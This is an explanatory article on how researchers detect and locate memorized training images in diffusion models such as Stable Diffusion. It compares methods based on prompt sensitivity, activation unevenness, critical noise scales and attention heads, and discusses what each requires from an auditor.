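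The same calculation can show which words trigger the copy. Wen and colleagues measured how much a small change in each token's encoding changes $d$. Some of the most important tokens were symbols or seemingly trivial words that a person probably would not have suspected.

Results for the method vary widely between studies. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* that it caught only 34% of memorized captions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at a 1% false-alarm rate. They used a different set of ordinary prompts, which may explain part of the variation, since the threshold depends on the highest-scoring ordinary prompts.

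### Uneven activations

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, developed a detector that doesn't need the prompt. They began with a simple denoising network that has one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = W_2\,h(x), \qquad h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1^{T}x)$$

When training images are few and far apart, one proven solution is for the network to store each image as a column of its weights. A noisy version of a stored image then strongly activates the hidden unit for that image and almost no others. When there are plenty of similar images, the network learns their shared structure and spreads the activation over many units.

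The standard deviation of the activations measures this unevenness. For example, the activations (0, 0, 8, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same total, but their standard deviations are 3.5 and 0. Zhang and colleagues check a generated picture by adding a little noise to it, running the denoising network once with an empty prompt, and calculating the standard deviation at one layer. A value above a threshold suggests that the picture is a copy of a training image.

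On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method had an AUROC of 0.987 and caught 96% of copies with a 1% false alarm rate. On a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, it had an AUROC of 0.995. The ImageNet test was easier than an audit would be, because the researchers counted images with a similarity above 0.9 as copies and those below 0.5 as new, and excluded everything in between.

If a real model also stored a copy in one or a few units, looking at individual neurons might be more useful for finding copies than for finding ordinary concepts. But a high standard deviation doesn't identify which picture was copied or show that its activation pattern is unique.

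Memorized images also respond differently to steering. As Zhang and colleagues increased the strength of a style direction added to Stable Diffusion's activations, new images changed gradually, while memorized images changed little at first and then switched abruptly. An auditor using concept sliders might notice this pattern, but it would be weak evidence of copying, because Ezra and colleagues found that sliders can also produce it in ordinary images.

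### Testing whether the model holds on to an image

Both detectors examine something the model is generating or has generated. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, instead start with a candidate image and test whether the model preserves it. They fix the noise level $\sigma$ and repeatedly feed the denoiser its own estimate of the clean image:

$$x_{k+1} = D_\sigma(x_k)$$

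At low noise levels, even an ordinary picture changes slowly. At higher levels, an ordinary picture drifts away from the original, while a memorized one stays close to it. The "critical scale" is the highest noise level at which a picture stays close to the original for a fixed number of rounds.

An ideal denoiser outputs a weighted average of the training images, in which image $x_i$ has a weight proportional to $\exp(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ for input $x$. Suppose the training set contains only the candidate and one other image at a distance of 2. With $\sigma=0.5$, the other image has a weight of about 0.0003, so the candidate barely moves. With $\sigma=2$, its weight is 0.38, and one round moves the candidate more than a third of the way towards it. With eight copies of the candidate in the training set and $\sigma=2$, the other image's weight would be only 0.07. A candidate therefore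 has a higher critical scale if it is duplicated or far from other training images.

This could reveal copies too rare to find by generating images. The researchers trained small models on 10,000 photographs plus some added pictures, each included between 1 and 32 times. Among 100,000 generated images per model, copies appeared only of pictures included about eight times or more. With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the critical scale flagged many of the pictures that had never appeared:

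| Added pictures | Flagged, among those never generated |
|---|---|
| Coloured handwritten digits | 88% |
| House numbers | 49% |
| Photographs of the same ten kinds of object | 26% |
| Photographs of other objects | 22% |

The digits looked least like the rest of the training set, so the result fits the theory that isolated pictures are easier to memorize. But these models took no prompts, and if a picture doesn't appear in 100,000 attempts, it may never reach a user. With a text-to-image model, an unusual caption might make the model generate it, but the researchers didn't test this.

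The paper compared 70 exact copies and 24 template copies with 94 ordinary training images on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its best score had an AUROC of 0.997 for exact copies and 0.993 for templates, slightly below the 0.999 of Wen and colleagues' method. The critical scale was better at recognising when a memorized template had the wrong caption (0.939, compared with 0.696 for a version of the older method that also used the image). However, the variant that was best at this was much worse at distinguishing templates from ordinary images, so an auditor would need to choose a variant for each task.

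López Amado and colleagues also calculated the critical scale separately for each part of an image. In one example, it was high for a room that looked the same in every generated image and low for the room's curtains, whose pattern varied. Such a map could help an auditor see which part of a template came from the training data, but the evidence so far consists of examples.

### Where memorization sits

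If all memorized images used the same part of the network, an auditor could find that part with known copies and then use it to look for unknown ones. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024) argues that they share a region of activation space, and that deleting it can reduce copying. Later work has found more specific locations, but also reasons to doubt that all memorized images share one.

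Kim and No traced much of the copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to the way it encodes short prompts. The text encoder always outputs 77 vectors. It marks the end of the prompt with a special token and repeats that token to fill the remaining places. The vector for the end token summarises the whole prompt, so a short prompt gives the image model dozens of near-identical summaries.

Researchers set different vectors to zero for 458 captions that reliably cause exact copying, then measured how similar the resulting images were to those from the unaltered encodings.

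| Vectors set to zero | SSCD |
|---|---|
| The original end token | 0.95 |
| The words of the prompt | 0.42 |
| The repeated end tokens | 0.07 |
| The original and repeated end tokens | 0.04 |

Removing the original end token made almost no difference because its repetitions carried the same information. Removing the repetitions stopped the copying, even though the prompt's words remained. Replacing the repetitions with exclamation marks and removing the original end token reduced the similarity to 0.08, with little effect on how well the images matched the prompts.

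An auditor using an SAE trained on a text encoder could miss the vectors that cause the copying if they look only at features active on the prompt's words. Including the filler positions would help, but the features there might only describe the prompt's meaning, without indicating that the image model will reproduce a training image.

Kim and No also argue that the repeated tokens explain why exact copying is much rarer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a different filler token. *You Don't Need All That Attention* attributes the similar decline in version 2.0 to the removal of duplicate images from its training data. Comparing the versions can't show which explanation is right, because both the encoder and the data changed. Template copying continues in version 2.0, so the repeated tokens can't be the whole explanation.

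Each of the image model's cross-attention layers has several "heads", which calculate attention separately. Lian and colleagues compared each head's attention patterns with and without the prompt. For memorized captions, the patterns differed unusually strongly in a few heads in the first four of the 16 layers. Switching off the three heads with the largest differences in a layer reduced copying much more than switching off three random heads, and switching off the three with the smallest differences had almost no effect.

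To weaken these heads without switching them off, the researchers used a direction. If $H^c$ and $H^u$ are a head's outputs with and without the prompt, the direction is $R = H^c - H^u$, and the altered output is

$$\tilde{H}^c = H^c - \lambda\,\frac{\langle H^c,R\rangle}{\|R\|^2}\,R$$

Suppose $H^c$ is (4, 3) and $H^u$ is (1, 3). The direction is (3, 0), and with $\lambda=1$ the altered output is (0, 3). The formula removes everything along the direction, including the 1 that was there without the prompt.

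Like a concept slider, the method uses a pair of prompts, but one is empty and the method calculates a new direction for each caption. Nobody has to name what the copied picture shows. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average SSCD fell from 0.51 to 0.16, while the CLIP score fell from 0.30 to 0.26. Setting the selected heads' outputs to zero reduced copying just as much but lowered the CLIP score to 0.25. Choosing the right heads therefore seems to matter more than the direction, which mainly preserves slightly more of the prompt's meaning.

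The heads can also be used to detect memorized captions. Adding up the largest differences in two of the early layers gave an AUROC of 0.984 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and caught 78% of them with 1% false alarms. On version 2.0, the method caught 54%.

There is little evidence for newer models. In Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer, only 32 of the 500 captions gave an SSCD score above even 0.3. Lian and colleagues reduced the average score for those 32 from 0.34 to 0.22. But the captions came from research on older models, so Stable Diffusion 3 may have memorized other pictures that this test can't detect.

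*Finding DoRI* (2025) challenges the idea that a memorized image has a fixed location in the model's weights. Removing the weights that seem responsible can stop the model from copying the image when given the original caption, but the paper shows that small changes to the caption's encoding bring the copy back. Encodings that trigger the same image can be far apart and produce different activations, and different methods choose different weights to remove for the same image.

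Lian and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict this, because they select heads separately for each caption. Their selected heads contained 61% of the neurons that an earlier method had linked to memorization, so the two methods partly agree. But although their method reduces copying for known captions, other encodings might still produce the same pictures through different heads. Varying activations would also be a problem for an SAE, because a feature that responds to a copy under one prompt might stay inactive when another prompt produces the same picture.

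### What an auditor needs

The methods differ most in what the auditor must already have. The AUROCs in the table come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Starting point | Access to the model | AUROC on Stable Diffusion 1.x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing 16 images from one prompt | Prompt | Finished images | 0.934 |
| Wen and colleagues | Prompt | Noise predictions | 0.998 |
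| Lian and colleagues | Prompt | Attention patterns | 0.984 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generated image | Activations | 0.987 |
| López Amado and colleagues | Candidate image and its caption | Noise predictions | 0.997 for exact copies |
| Bohacek and colleagues | Training image and its caption | Finished images | Not measured |

Every method needs some input. The critical scale suits a photographer who wants to know whether a model has memorized a particular picture. Zhang and colleagues' detector is more useful to an auditor with no picture in mind, because it can check any generated image without needing the prompt or the training data. Comparing several images from one prompt is the only option in the table for someone who has neither the training data nor access to the model's internals.

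The auditor still has to find prompts that cause copying. At 0.2 seconds per prompt, Wen and colleagues' one-step check would take about 55 hours to test a million prompts on one GPU. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 10,000 prompts, and rechecking those with four images and ten steps would take another 21 hours. The auditor could then generate a few more images from each remaining prompt and see whether the same picture kept appearing.

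If only one prompt in a million makes the model reproduce a particular training image, a random sample of a million prompts has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt. Even if the sample contains one, the one-step check could miss it. Captions from the training data, if the auditor can get them, would be a better starting point than ordinary users' prompts.
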